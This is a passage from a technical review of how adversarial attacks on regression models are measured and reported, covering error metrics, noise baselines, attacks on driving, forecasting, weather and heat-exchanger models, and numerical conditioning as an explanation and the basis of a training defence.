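Under the ℓ∞ budget, the attack moved predictions 4.7 times as far as Gaussian noise but only 2.2 times as far as binary noise. Binary noise is the fairer baseline for an ℓ∞ attack because it presumably moves every input up or down by the full budget, whereas rescaled Gaussian noise moves only its largest entry that far. Under the ℓ1 budget, the best attack puts the whole budget on one input, while all the noise spreads it across many. Changing one input chosen at random would be a fairer baseline there.

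*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023) describes a stronger baseline, the repeated noise attack, which draws noise many times and keeps the draw that degrades the model most. For a linear model with 100 inputs and an ℓ2 budget, a typical draw moves the output about 8% as far as the worst perturbation does, and the best of 100 draws moves it about 25% as far. This baseline also represents a realistic attacker who can test inputs but has no access to gradients.

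Some researchers use a single score to compare the error under attack with the error under random perturbations. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Linear and Deep-Learning Regressions in Astronomy*, Huang, Martin and colleagues tested models that infer a star's properties from its spectrum, the brightness of its light at each wavelength. They attacked 1,000 spectra with FGSM and divided the resulting RMSE by the RMSE under random perturbations, a ratio they call the sensitivity quotient. At a step size of 0.01, the quotient was 6.92 for a linear model, 6.93 for a Bayesian neural network called AstroNN, and 4.50 for The Cannon, which models how a star's properties produce its spectrum. The researchers conclude that The Cannon is the most robust of the three.

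The quotient alone can't support that conclusion. Consider three linear models with coefficients (6, 0, 0), (3, −2, 1) and (2, 2, 2). An ℓ∞ attack moves all three predictions by 6ε, so the models are equally vulnerable. Noise that moves each input up or down by ε at random has a root-mean-square effect of 6ε, 3.7ε and 3.5ε, which gives quotients of 1, 1.6 and 1.7. The model with the lowest quotient is the one most affected by noise. Ranking the models by robustness also requires the RMSE under attack. Huang and colleagues also describe the attacks as not very successful compared with those on image classifiers, and they had tried only FGSM.

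David Hogg, one of the project's mentors, suggested comparing an attack with a real physical change instead. His blog post *my definition of an adversarial attack* (2019) sets three conditions: the perturbation must be small, it must be orthogonal to v, the direction in which the data should change when the star's property changes, and it must move the output much further than an equally long step along v would. The second condition resembles the requirement that consistent attacks on linear classifiers leave the true score unchanged.

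This baseline does not penalise a model for responding to genuine signals. For example, a model may have w = (3, −2, 1) when the true coefficients are (3, −2, 0.5) and v is parallel to them. A unit step along v moves the prediction by 3.7, but a unit step orthogonal to v moves it by at most 0.5, so no perturbation counts as a successful attack. However, the baseline requires knowing v independently of the model. Hogg thinks this is possible for stellar spectra, but not in every field.

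### Averages, medians, tails and thresholds

Each measure so far averages over records, and different attacks can produce the same average. Suppose a model makes an error of 1 on each of 100 records. Attack A adds 2 to every error, attack B adds 20 to ten of them, and attack C adds 100 to two of them.

| Measure after the attack | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| RMSE | 3.0 | 6.7 | 14.3 |
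| Median error | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 95th percentile of error | 3 | 21 | 1 |
| Share of errors above 2 | 100% | 10% | 2% |
| Share of errors above 5 | 0% | 10% | 2% |

The MAE is the same for all three. The RMSE differs, but an RMSE of 6.7 could also come from a uniform error of 6.7, so it doesn't show how many records are affected. The median reflects neither B nor C, because most records are untouched. The 95th percentile reflects B but not C, whose damage lies further out in the tail. The 99th percentile would reflect C, but with 100 records it depends on one or two observations.

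The success rate ranks A and B differently at tolerances of 2 and 5, as happened with the steering attacks. It also ignores how far beyond the tolerance an error lies, so C looks like the mildest attack at a tolerance of 2, although it causes by far the largest errors. With a strict tolerance, noise may never succeed, as in the brain-signal experiments of Meng and colleagues. A rate of 0% doesn't show whether the noise had no effect or fell just short of the tolerance. They resolved this by also reporting the RMSE and the average output, which noise barely changed.

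An attack's success rate depends on which records are counted. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, note that a classifier's accuracy under attack equals one minus the attack's success rate only if the attacker starts from correctly classified inputs. Similarly, if 15% of a regression model's predictions are outside the tolerance before any attack, a success rate of 40% could mean that the attack spoiled 40% of the good predictions or, if the original 15% are counted as successes, only 25% of all predictions. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020), a study of driving models, avoids this ambiguity by measuring the change from the model's prediction on the unaltered input, but this also counts corrections of bad predictions as successes.

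Results at a single budget can mislead, just as results at a single tolerance can. For classifiers, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes plotting accuracy against the budget, but warns that the area under this curve is an unfair way to compare models because it depends on their accuracy before the attack. A curve of fooling error avoids this problem because it starts at zero for every model. On the flight data, the fooling error under ℓ2 attack was 0.0118 at a budget of 0.1 and 0.0240 at 0.2. The error grows almost linearly with the budget, so the slope of the curve summarizes the attack over that range.

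### What the evaluator sees and what the operator sees

Someone evaluating a model has the original inputs and usually the true values, but an operator running it has only the model's outputs and the inputs that arrive, which may have been altered. The operator therefore cannot compute any of the measures above when a prediction is made, because even the fooling error requires the original input.

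An attack can be obvious to the evaluator and almost invisible to the operator. The model in the first example has errors with a standard deviation of 5. Suppose its predictions have a standard deviation of 10 and are uncorrelated with its errors, and the attack pushes each prediction 3 units away from the truth, sometimes up and sometimes down. The evaluator sees the RMSE rise by 52%, while the operator sees no change in the average prediction and an increase in the standard deviation from 10 to only 10.4.

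Suppose the attacker instead raises every prediction by 3. The RMSE rises by only 17%, to 5.8, because some predictions had been too low and raising them offsets part of the added error. But the average prediction is now 3 units higher. Over 400 records, chance would usually shift it by about 0.5, so an operator who tracks the average would notice. The perturbation that maximises squared error is therefore harder to spot from outputs alone. A genuine change in the data could also shift the average, so tracking it could cause false alarms.

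Operators can also inspect the inputs. The 5G attacker in Legashev and colleagues' study wants to overstate signal loss so that users lose access to the base station. The researchers kept the perturbations small because they reasoned that a very large deviation would look like an outlier. They trained classifiers to recognise altered records, and the best had precision and recall of about 98%. After they removed the records it flagged, the MSE fell to 37.55, slightly below its original value.

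That is a strong result against a known attack, but the detector had learned from labelled examples of the same attack. The attack may also have been unusually easy to detect. Its budget appears to have been about 10⁻¹⁰ for every input. That is negligible for a distance in metres but could be large for received power in watts, another input. The final MSE also covers only the records the detector kept, so it doesn't measure the effect of discarding the rest.

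A check on inputs can miss an attack if it uses the wrong summary of the data. *Plausible Adversarial Attacks on Direct Parameter Inference Models in Astrophysics* (2022) tested a network that infers properties of the universe from maps of its matter. Cosmologists usually summarise such maps by their power spectrum, which records how much structure there is at each scale. The attack changed the power spectrum by much less than it naturally varies, so a check on it would have found nothing unusual, but the network's inferences shifted. Because the network outputs a probability distribution, the researchers measured the shift by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its predictions before and after the attack, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The divergence averaged 1.05. A distortion designed to resemble an unknown physical effect caused a shift almost as large, at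 0.98, so an operator who did notice something wrong might blame the instrument or the physics rather than an attack.

### Which measures to report together

An evaluation should report the MAE and RMSE against the true values, before and after the attack, over all records. Together they show how much the attack typically increases the error and whether a few large errors dominate. The evaluation should also report the fooling error, because comparing it with the rise in MAE shows how much of the change in predictions was harmful. If true values are unavailable, only the fooling error can be reported, and readers should not take it for a loss of accuracy.

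All of these measures should also be reported for random noise with the same norm as the attack, at several budgets and preferably including the worst result from many noise draws. Ratios such as growth SMAPE and the sensitivity quotient are best reported as extras, next to the errors used to compute them. Percentage errors are suitable only if the true values stay well away from zero.

A high percentile of the errors, or the largest error, reveals damage that averages can obscure. A success rate is also useful when the tolerance has a practical meaning, such as the steering error that takes a car out of its lane. It should appear with the share of predictions that were outside the tolerance before the attack. The average and spread of the outputs, and the share of altered inputs that a realistic check would reject, indicate whether an operator could have noticed the attack before the true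 values became known.

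## Attacks on steering, time-series, weather and simulation models

Many regression models predict a sequence, a map or several quantities at once. An attack can ruin one part of the output and leave the rest almost intact, so an evaluator has to decide which errors matter. Input readings from successive hours and neighbouring places are also related, so a perturbation can be small in every input and still produce a combination of readings that could not occur.

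### Steering and acceleration together

*UniAda*, the study that turned a steering angle of 0.1° into 21°, looks for one perturbation that shifts a car's steering and acceleration together. The attacker has to weight the two errors deliberately, or the choice of units will determine which perturbation scores higher. Suppose one perturbation changes the steering by 10° and another changes the acceleration by 2 m/s². If the attacker adds up raw changes, the steering perturbation scores higher, 10 to 2. With steering measured in radians, 10° is only 0.17, so the acceleration perturbation scores higher. Attacks on classifiers avoid this problem because a classifier's scores share one scale.

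The two errors can also make each other worse. A car that speeds up while turning leaves its lane sooner, so separate success rates for steering and acceleration can understate the danger. *UniAda* measures steering success on single images, so its rates don't distinguish a wrong angle on one frame, which the next frame may correct, from a sustained turn.

### Forecasts pushed towards a chosen shape

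A time-series model predicts the next several readings in a series from past ones. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked six foundation models, which learn from data in many fields so that they can forecast a new series without further training. The eight test datasets included road traffic, electricity use, solar power and US births. Each model saw 128 past readings, and the attacker could change between a quarter and all of them, usually the most recent ones.

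An untargeted attack pushed the forecast away from the model's original one. A targeted attack pulled it towards an altered version of the original, which the researchers made by scaling it, flipping it, adding a steady drift or changing only a few time steps. Neither attack requires knowledge of the future.

The researchers scored untargeted attacks by the relative increase in error, so a score of 1 means the error doubled. The table gives the range across the eight datasets for PGD and SimBA, a random search that only queries the model.

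| Model | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.6 to 48.8 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| Chronos | Not tested | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| TabPFN-TS | Not tested | 0.52 to 2.50 |

TimesFM's error grew to almost 50 times its original size in the worst case. Zhang and colleagues warn that this score, like growth SMAPE, exaggerates the damage when the original error is very small. PGD did little damage to TimeMoE, but SimBA, which doesn't use gradients, did more on all eight datasets. PGD's scores were therefore probably low because it failed to find effective perturbations, not because few exist. The researchers suspect that TimeMoE's gating, which sends inputs to different parts of the network, disrupts the gradients.

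These scores average over budgets that let each reading change by 0.25 to 1 times the variance of the input series, although the paper describes the perturbations as minimal. For a series with a variance of 1, the largest budget is one standard deviation. Because the budget is based on variance, its size relative to the readings also depends on the units. Converting kilowatts to watts multiplies the readings by 1,000 and the variance by 1,000,000, so the same ε allows changes 1,000 times as large relative to the readings unless someone rescales the series first.

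The finding that longer histories make models more vulnerable has a similar problem. Extending the input from 128 to 512 readings raised the error under PGD more than sevenfold, but the attacker changed half the readings in each case, which meant 64 in the short history and 256 in the long one.

For targeted attacks, the score is the share of the distance to the target that the attack removes, so it cannot exceed 1. Targets that changed the whole forecast were easier to approach than targets that changed a few steps. Sometimes a larger perturbation budget brought the forecast no closer to the target than a smaller one did, or left it further away. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack can't get worse, and the decline must come from the search algorithm.

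*Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Carlini-Wagner attack to two forecasting models, PatchTST and DLinear. The attack minimises the squared distance between the forecast and a target sequence, plus a term that compares their frequencies. On weather data, it reduced the average distance between PatchTST's forecast and the target from 0.216 to 0.086.

Their target was the true future values, each raised by 10% of its size. A forecast that hit this target would be off by only 10%, which may be less than the model's ordinary error, so a successful attack could make the forecast more accurate. An attacker would also need to know the future values to construct the target. Targets based on the model's own forecast, like those of Zhang and colleagues, avoid both problems.

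### Choosing when to attack

An attacker who can tamper with only a few readings has to choose when to do it. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a small neural network that predicts the next minute's electricity use. One dataset has over two million readings from a single household, and the other covers 25 houses in the Austin, Texas area. The attacker knows the model, sees recent data as they arrive and perturbs fewer than 10% of time steps. Inputs are scaled from 0 to 1, and the attacker can change each value by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15.

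*INTARG* sets no threshold for success and reports RMSE over the attacked time steps. Across all tests, this error was 1.08 to 2.42 times as high as under an earlier attack that does not choose when to attack. The ratios therefore don't measure how much the error rose from the forecast before any attack.

Even that comparison may exaggerate the attack's effect. *INTARG* attacks when the model's prediction interval, the range expected to contain the next reading, is unusually wide. The paper treats a wide interval as a sign of confidence, but it normally indicates uncertainty, so the attack probably selects moments when the forecast is already poor. Suppose the error without an attack is 0.20 at those moments and 0.05 on average, and a perturbation adds 0.05 in both cases. The error under attack is then 2.5 times as large at the selected moments (0.25 versus 0.10), although the perturbation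 added the same amount.

The published results fit this explanation. The table shows the RMSE on the Austin houses under an iterative version of FGSM.

| Budget | *INTARG* | Earlier attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.241 | 0.100 | 0.141 |
| 0.10 | 0.268 | 0.140 | 0.128 |
| 0.15 | 0.289 | 0.177 | 0.112 |

The difference shrinks as the budget grows, whereas it should widen if better timing made each perturbation more harmful. Extrapolating the two trends linearly to a budget of zero gives errors of roughly 0.22 and 0.06, which suggests that most of the difference existed before the attack. The RMSE of the unattacked forecast at the same time steps would show whether it did.

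Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues also found that a detector performed worse against *INTARG*. With single-step FGSM on the household data, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.369 to 0.165 at the smallest budget. They explain that the detector still caught a large share of the attacks but raised many more false alarms. An operator would therefore get some warning, but it might not be worth acting on.

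### Keeping past readings consistent

A model that looks back over 96 readings uses each reading in up to 96 successive forecasts. Most attacks perturb the input to each forecast separately, so they might raise Monday's noon reading in one input and lower it in the next. An attacker who falsified the reading once, at the meter, could only give every forecast the same false value.

*INTARG* appears to have this problem too. It perturbs the input for a selected forecast but leaves the input for the next unselected forecast clean, although the two inputs share nearly all their readings.

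Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, require a reading's perturbation to be the same in every forecast that uses the reading. Their attack chooses each perturbation for its combined effect on those forecasts. They tested four models on data about electricity transformers, electricity consumption and road traffic, changing each reading by up to 10% of its value. The MSE rose by an average of 10.9% on the transformer data, 25.7% on the consumption data and 9.5% on the traffic data.

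Attacks are much weaker when they have to be consistent. On the traffic data, gradient attacks on TimesNet, one of the four models, raised the MSE by 60% to 105% (the RMSE by 26% to 43%) when they treated each forecast separately. The consistent attack raised the MSE by 15% (the RMSE by 7%). Making an ordinary attack consistent by picking one of each reading's conflicting perturbations at random works even less well. FGSM modified this way raised the MSE by 4% instead of 86%.

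This comparison covers only one model and one dataset, but the size of the drop suggests that many published attacks on forecasts overstate what an attacker could do to a real data stream. Even the consistent attack needs information that a live attacker would not have. To perturb Monday's noon reading, it uses forecasts made over the following days and the true values those forecasts were meant to predict. The attack also depends on knowing the model. Perturbations designed for TimesNet raised the MSE of the other three models by less than 1% on average.

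### Fabricated and hidden weather

AI weather models start from a grid describing the current atmosphere. Forecasters build this grid through data assimilation, which combines observations from satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations with an earlier short-range forecast. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) attacks GenCast, a Google model that produces a set of possible forecasts from each starting grid.

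Their attacker knows the model and adds noise to the grid two days before the target time. The noise must average zero for each variable, such as temperature or pressure. Its size cannot exceed 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, which is the gap between a short-range forecast and the assimilated grid. The researchers argue that one satellite out of the roughly 100 in use could introduce this much noise. They also describe the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, but their limit applies to the size of the noise, not the number of values altered, so the attack may change all of the grid's more than five million values.

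An attack counted as fabricating an extreme event if it pushed the forecast far enough from the normal value for that place and date. The researchers based the threshold on the 99th percentile of each year's largest deviations in the historical record. They tested 100 populous places, each at a random time in 2022. On average, the attack needed noise of about 0.08% to fabricate extreme heat or wind, and less than 0.05% for extreme rain. At the full 0.25%, it added 24.6°C to the temperature, 30.7 m/s to the wind speed or 221 mm to 12 hours of rain.

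These numbers are far larger than the errors in most of the tabular studies. The threshold matters little for them, since an extra 221 mm of rain would count as extreme almost anywhere, but it matters more at the smaller noise levels. The researchers averaged the threshold over all grid points, so the same deviation counts as extreme whether the local weather is steady or varies widely.

Hiding an event requires the opposite change. Imgrund and colleagues tested this on three past disasters by perturbing the grid two and a half days before each one's peak. The altered forecast for Cyclone Amphan in 2020 showed no rain in the target region, because the storm appeared to release its rain over the ocean and weaken before landfall. The attack on the Hurricane Katrina forecast moved the predicted landfall away from New Orleans. For the 2006 European heat wave, the attack removed the extreme heat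 but predicted 5 to 10°C around the North Sea, which a forecaster would probably question during a heat wave. These three chosen examples show that hiding an event is possible, but they do not give a success rate.

A false storm warning can cause a needless evacuation, while a missing one can leave people in danger. The two errors need different defences. An operator could run a conventional physics-based model whenever the AI model predicts an extreme event, but a hidden event would never trigger that check. If the two models disagree about a predicted storm, the AI model may still be right, since it can sometimes predict extreme events earlier than the physics-based model.

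The researchers also tested whether a defender could notice the added noise. They assumed the defender knew the normal amount of noise exactly and could check whether the total had increased. This test detected about 3% of attacks on temperature and wind and 0.2% of attacks on rain. It would have caught over 95% of most attacks made with two earlier methods, which needed more noise. But the test measures only the amount of noise, so a detector that looked for unusual spatial patterns might do better.

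The attack's main limitation is that it changes the assimilated grid directly. A real attacker would control only some of the observations, which the assimilation process blends with many others. Forecasters also issue new forecasts as observations arrive, so the attacker would have to keep the forecast wrong until someone acted on it. Keeping the model secret would also help the defender, because a black-box attack that needed 1,000 queries would take about 500 days on a system that runs every 12 hours.

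### How far local changes spread

In the heat wave experiment, Imgrund and colleagues targeted only the eastern part of the affected area, but the extreme heat also disappeared from neighbouring areas. When they attacked the wind forecast for Katrina, the predicted air pressure changed too. A weather model learns that conditions in nearby places change together, as do related variables, so an attack on one part of the map can alter the rest in a believable way. Measuring error only in the target region would leave out these wider changes.

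The attacker could add noise anywhere on the globe, so this result doesn't show that a local change to the input spreads. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a more local attack on FourCastNet, a weather model that predicts 20 variables. They tried to make its 24-hour forecast resemble conditions 120 hours ahead. One version of the attack changed only the temperature near the ground, and another changed it only over part of South America.

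The regional attack changed the temperature forecast only within South America, and it did not reproduce the target temperatures. Arif and colleagues suggest that the model may mix information between neighbouring places and so dilute a local perturbation, but they did not test this. The two studies are compatible, since changes had two and a half days to develop in GenCast's forecast and one day in FourCastNet's, and the attacks had different constraints.

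Arif and colleagues report that their perturbations were smaller than random noise that barely affects FourCastNet. The ℓ2 norm of the regional perturbation was 0.105 times that of the noise, and the norm of the global temperature perturbation was 0.565 times. But the noise covered all 20 variables at every point on the globe, about 20.8 million values, while the regional attack changed only 60,000. Measured over only the values each attack altered, the root-mean-square change was about twice that of the noise for the regional attack and 2.5 times for the global temperature attack. The researchers present the effects mostly as maps, which makes it hard to compare the size of the effects with the GenCast results.

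### A simulated heat exchanger

Engineers train neural networks to imitate slow physics simulations. Roy and colleagues used a gradient-free search method to attack four such networks, which model a type of heat exchanger studied for advanced nuclear reactors. Each network's 102 inputs are the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid and the heat flux at 100 points along the wall. It predicts the pressure and three components of velocity at 3,977 points, a total of 15,908 outputs.

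The researchers measure the distance between the predictions before and after the attack, relative to the size of the original predicted field. They count an attack as successful if this relative error exceeds a threshold, mainly 30%. Before any attack, the networks' errors against the true values were only 1.3% to 1.5%. The table shows the percentage of 310 test cases in which the attack succeeded by changing one input, and then by changing three.

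| Threshold | MIMONet | NOMAD | S-DeepONet | POD-DeepONet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 / 100 | 87.0 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| 20% | 55.8 / 67.4 | 54.2 / 80.9 | 51.9 / 100 | 71.3 / 73.6 |
| 30% | 9.4 / 13.1 | 8.6 / 22.6 | 17.1 / 94.5 | 24.5 / 25.2 |
| 40% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 77.7 | 0 / 0 |

In this table, the success rate of single-input attacks depends heavily on the threshold. They nearly always succeed at the 10% threshold and never at 40%. The threshold also changes which networks appear most vulnerable. With one altered input, S-DeepONet is the least vulnerable network at 20% but the second most vulnerable at 30%. With three altered inputs, it is clearly the most vulnerable at 30% and 40%. Random changes within the same limits succeeded in at most 8.7% of cases at the 30% threshold, so the networks are not simply unstable.

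Part of the explanation is how many inputs each network depends on. If sᵢ is the length of the Jacobian's column for input i, the effective number of inputs is

(Σ sᵢ)² / Σ sᵢ²

This measure equals 1 if only one input matters and 102 if all matter equally. It is about 1 for POD-DeepONet, 4 for S-DeepONet and 32 for the other two. Because POD-DeepONet has only one influential input, changing ten inputs instead of one raises the success rate at 30% only from 24.5% to 29.6%. S-DeepONet reads the heat flux values in order, and the last few have the strongest effect on its final internal state, so three well-chosen changes are enough.

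Roy and colleagues also attribute POD-DeepONet's relative resistance to low overall sensitivity, because its average column is about one-eighth as long as MIMONet's. Most of that gap comes from averaging one long column with 101 that are almost zero. Combining the columns as a root of summed squares narrows the gap considerably, giving about 0.030 for POD-DeepONet and 0.042 for MIMONet. Roy and colleagues argue more convincingly that building its output from 32 fixed patterns restricts how POD-DeepONet's predicted field can distort.

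The error also varies widely between outputs, which the overall figure does not show. In attacks that passed the 30% threshold, the average error was 53% to 73% for pressure, 35% to 55% for velocity along the channel and 15% to 49% for the sideways velocities. These attacks would badly mislead an engineer who needs the pressure, but the error in a sideways velocity might be only half the threshold. The paper warns that an attack could hide dangerous temperatures, but these networks do not output temperature, so that would require a further calculation or a different model.

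Some of the change in output may be correct, because the true pressure and velocities would also change if the fluid entered faster. In the examples for MIMONet and NOMAD, the attack raised the inlet speed from about 4.5 to 4.8 m/s, or 7%. In a simple channel, this should raise velocities by roughly 7% and the pressure drop by up to about 14%. Errors above 30% are therefore probably due mostly to the networks. Running the original simulation on the altered inputs, as in Sun's work on other physics models, would show whether this is so. If the sensor reading is wrong and the fluid has not sped up, even a perfect simulator would give a wrong answer, and the remedy is a more reliable sensor.

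### Whether the altered inputs could occur

Roy and colleagues kept every input within its normal operating range, and all their successful single-input attacks passed a check for unusual individual values. But normal values can still form an abnormal combination. In this benchmark, the heat flux follows a smooth curve along the wall, so changing a few isolated points leaves spikes that would probably show up if each reading were compared with its neighbours.

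That check would not help with the inlet speed or temperature, which have no neighbours. For three of the four networks, every successful single-input attack changed one of these two inputs. The researchers recommend protecting those two sensors first, which seems sensible at any threshold.

In the attacks on FourCastNet, a smoothness penalty removed the visible patches from the altered maps. The attack changed temperature but not wind or pressure, although the three are related in the real atmosphere. Arif and colleagues consider this stealthy because fewer variables look different, but a meteorologist who checked the variables against each other might find it suspicious.

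The GenCast attack seems more plausible because its noise is far smaller than the ordinary uncertainty in each variable. Its weakness is that an attacker would have to produce this noise on the model's input grid by falsifying observations, which is difficult. Imgrund and colleagues expect this to become easier as AI models take over data assimilation, because an attacker could then compute gradients back to the individual observations.

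### Thresholds and the errors that matter

An attack's measured success depends most on the threshold when many of its effects fall close to that threshold. The largest errors that Roy and colleagues found were 38.3% for MIMONet and 37.0% for POD-DeepONet, so raising the threshold from 30% to 40% makes both networks appear completely safe. The full-strength attacks on GenCast went so far past their threshold that a stricter one would make little difference. Reporting the largest errors, or success rates at several thresholds as Roy and colleagues do, lets readers see how much a result depends on the threshold.

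The right threshold also depends on how people use the output. A weather service issues a warning when the forecast for a place passes a set level, so the GenCast threshold is close to a real decision. For a driving model, the threshold should limit how far the car drifts, which depends on steering, speed and time together. For electricity, an error at peak demand usually costs more than the same error at night, but RMSE weights both equally. An average error of 30% across a heat exchanger has no obvious link to a safety limit, because such limits usually apply to the highest pressure or temperature at any point. A 10% error where the pressure or temperature peaks could matter more than a 40% error where the fluid barely moves.

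## Numerical stability as an explanation and as a defence

Small changes to the inputs of steering models, weather models and heat-exchanger networks can cause large changes in the outputs. Numerical analysts were measuring this kind of sensitivity long before anyone attacked a neural network. Nguyen and Raff drew on this work to argue that adversarial attacks on regression models may be a symptom of numerical instability, and they built a defence on that idea.

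### Condition numbers and Lipschitz constants

The absolute condition number of a function at x is the largest change in output per unit change in input, for vanishingly small changes:

κ(x) = limit as r → 0 of the largest ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ / ‖δ‖ over ‖δ‖ ≤ r

For a smooth function, κ(x) equals ‖J(x)‖, the operator norm of the Jacobian (University of Utah, *Lecture notes*, 2019). If the function has a single output, this is the dual norm of the gradient. To first order, an attacker with a budget of ε can move the output by up to εκ(x).

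The relative condition number compares percentage changes instead. The mathematician Higham (2020), in *What Is a Condition Number?*, gives the formula

‖x‖ ‖J(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

For f(x) = x², the absolute condition number is 2 at x = 1 and 20 at x = 10, but the relative condition number is 2 at both points, because a 1% rise in x always raises x² by about 2%. The relative condition number can grow without limit as the output approaches zero. For example, log x is about 0.01 at x = 1.01, and raising x by 1% roughly doubles that output. An attack budget is usually a fixed amount rather than a percentage of the input, so the absolute condition number is more useful here.

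Both numbers describe a single point, but an attacker can move the input away from it. Suppose a function is 0 up to x = 0.05 and then rises with a slope of 50. Its condition number at x = 0 is zero, yet an attacker who can change x by up to 0.1 can raise the output to 2.5.

A Lipschitz constant covers changes of any size. A function has Lipschitz constant K if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs. The constant is global if the inequality holds everywhere and local if it holds only in a region around x. In the example, K = 50, so the output can't move by more than 50 × 0.1 = 5. That is safe but twice the true figure, because half of the budget goes on the flat part. For a linear model there is no such gap. With w = (3, −2, 1) and changes measured in the ℓ∞ norm, the absolute condition number and the smallest Lipschitz constant are both 6 at every point.

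A global constant must be at least as large as the function's steepest slope. If the true function has a slope of 50 in one small region and 1 elsewhere, a model with K = 50 can be fifty times too sensitive over most of its range. Nguyen and Raff therefore aim for a local constant that varies with the input, although they knew of no method that could enforce one.

### Conditioning, stability and rounding error

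Numerical analysts call a function's sensitivity its conditioning and reserve "stability" for algorithms. Higham (2020), in *What is Numerical Stability?*, calls an algorithm backward stable if its computed answer is always the exact answer to an input altered by about as much as the computer's rounding errors.

The function f(x) = x is very well conditioned, but an unstable algorithm can still compute it badly. Suppose a program computes it as (1 + x) − 1 in single-precision arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. For x = 10⁻¹⁰, the sum rounds to 1 and the program returns 0. Conversely, even when a stable algorithm computes a badly conditioned function almost perfectly, a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output.

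Nguyen and Raff use "numerical stability" for the degree to which a function's output changes with its input, which is usually called conditioning. In those terms, they hypothesize that trained networks are ill-conditioned. Rounding error doesn't explain their attacks, which change inputs by up to 0.1, over a million times the relative rounding error of single precision, and would work just as well in exact arithmetic. As an example of concern about stability in neural networks, they mention the log-sum-exp trick, a standard way to avoid overflow when computing a classifier's loss. That trick offers no protection against an attacker because it changes how a program computes a function without changing the function.

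They also cite earlier work by Singh, Sinha and Krishnamurthy, who penalised the condition numbers of a network's individual layers and gained only a little robustness. This is not very surprising, because the usual condition number of a matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest, which doesn't measure absolute sensitivity. A layer that multiplies every input by 1,000 has the lowest possible condition number, 1, but it also multiplies every perturbation by 1,000.

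### Two models with the same predictions

Suppose a dataset has two inputs that are always equal, such as readings from two sensors that measure the same thing, and the value to be predicted equals both. A linear model with coefficients (0.5, 0.5) predicts perfectly. A model with coefficients (51, −50) also does, since 51x − 50x = x, so testing on ordinary data can't distinguish the two models.

An attacker can make the two models' predictions differ. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the attacker can move the first model's prediction by at most 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.1. Raising the first input by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 moves the second model's prediction by 0.1 × (51 + 50) = 10.1. This attack works because it makes the two inputs unequal, whereas they were equal throughout the training data. If the attacker had to keep them equal, both predictions would move by at most 0.1.

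Training can produce the coefficients (51, −50). Suppose that in one record the second sensor reads 0.01 too low and the recorded true value is 0.5 too high. These coefficients fit that record and all the others exactly, so ordinary least squares returns them. A change of 0.01 in one entry of the training data can therefore determine whether the model is safe. Finding the coefficients is itself an ill-conditioned problem, and here it produces a badly conditioned model. A ridge penalty would pull the coefficients back towards (0.5, 0.5).

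One of the datasets that Nguyen and Raff used, which contains simulated measurements of a frigate's gas-turbine engine, comes close to this example. *Use of Artificial Neural Network for Estimation of Propeller Torque Values* (Baressi Šegota, Štifanić and colleagues, 2020) lists the range of each input. The port and starboard propeller torques both run from 5.304 to 645.249 kNm, which suggests that they are equal in every record, though identical ranges don't prove it. Two other inputs, the temperature and pressure of the air entering the compressor, never change.

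Neural networks start from random weights, and training on data with duplicate or constant inputs would leave some of that randomness in place. Duplicate inputs receive equal updates, so any initial difference between their weights survives. A constant input usually becomes zero after normalisation, so its weights receive no updates. The remaining randomness doesn't affect accuracy on ordinary records, but an attacker can change these inputs like any others.

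### Why a regression model should not be flat

A model that always returns the same number has a condition number of zero, and no attack can change its output, but it is also useless. A classifier can be flat almost everywhere, since its output should change only at the boundaries between classes, but a regression model has to follow the true function. Nguyen and Raff argue that if the true function is steeper than the model, a penalty on the model's sensitivity forces it to underfit.

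Their defence, Adversarial Numerical Stability Regularization (ANSR), adds a penalty to the training loss. The simplest version would be

(y − f(x))² + λ × average of (f(x + δ) − f(x))²

where the average runs over random perturbations δ within some radius, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This version discourages every response to the input, including correct ones.

For each training example i, the full version treats a change of up to |yᵢ − yⱼ| as legitimate and does not penalise it. Here yᵢ is the example's true value and yⱼ is the true value of its nearest neighbour, j.

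The radius depends on the neighbour too. A fixed radius could stretch far past the neighbour where examples are dense, and the neighbour's true value would then be a poor guide to how much change to expect. ANSR therefore draws its perturbations from ‖δ‖ < β‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖, where β is a constant. If Δ = f(xᵢ + δ) − f(xᵢ), the penalty for example i is

average of Δ² where |Δ| > |yᵢ − yⱼ|, and 0 otherwise

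Training approximates the average with 100 random perturbations per example. The ratio |yᵢ − yⱼ| / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ acts as a rough local Lipschitz constant. With β = 1, a model can be as steep as the data between an example and its neighbour without penalty. With β = 8, only an eighth of that slope is penalty-free at the edge of the region.

In the two-sensor example, suppose a data point's nearest neighbour has both inputs higher by 0.1, so its true value is also higher by 0.1. With β = 1 and an ℓ∞ radius, each input can move independently by up to 0.1. The output of the (0.5, 0.5) model never moves by more than the allowance of 0.1, so its penalty is zero. The output of the (51, −50) model has an average squared change of about 17. ANSR therefore separates two models that ordinary training can't, without shrinking the good model's weights towards zero as a ridge penalty would.

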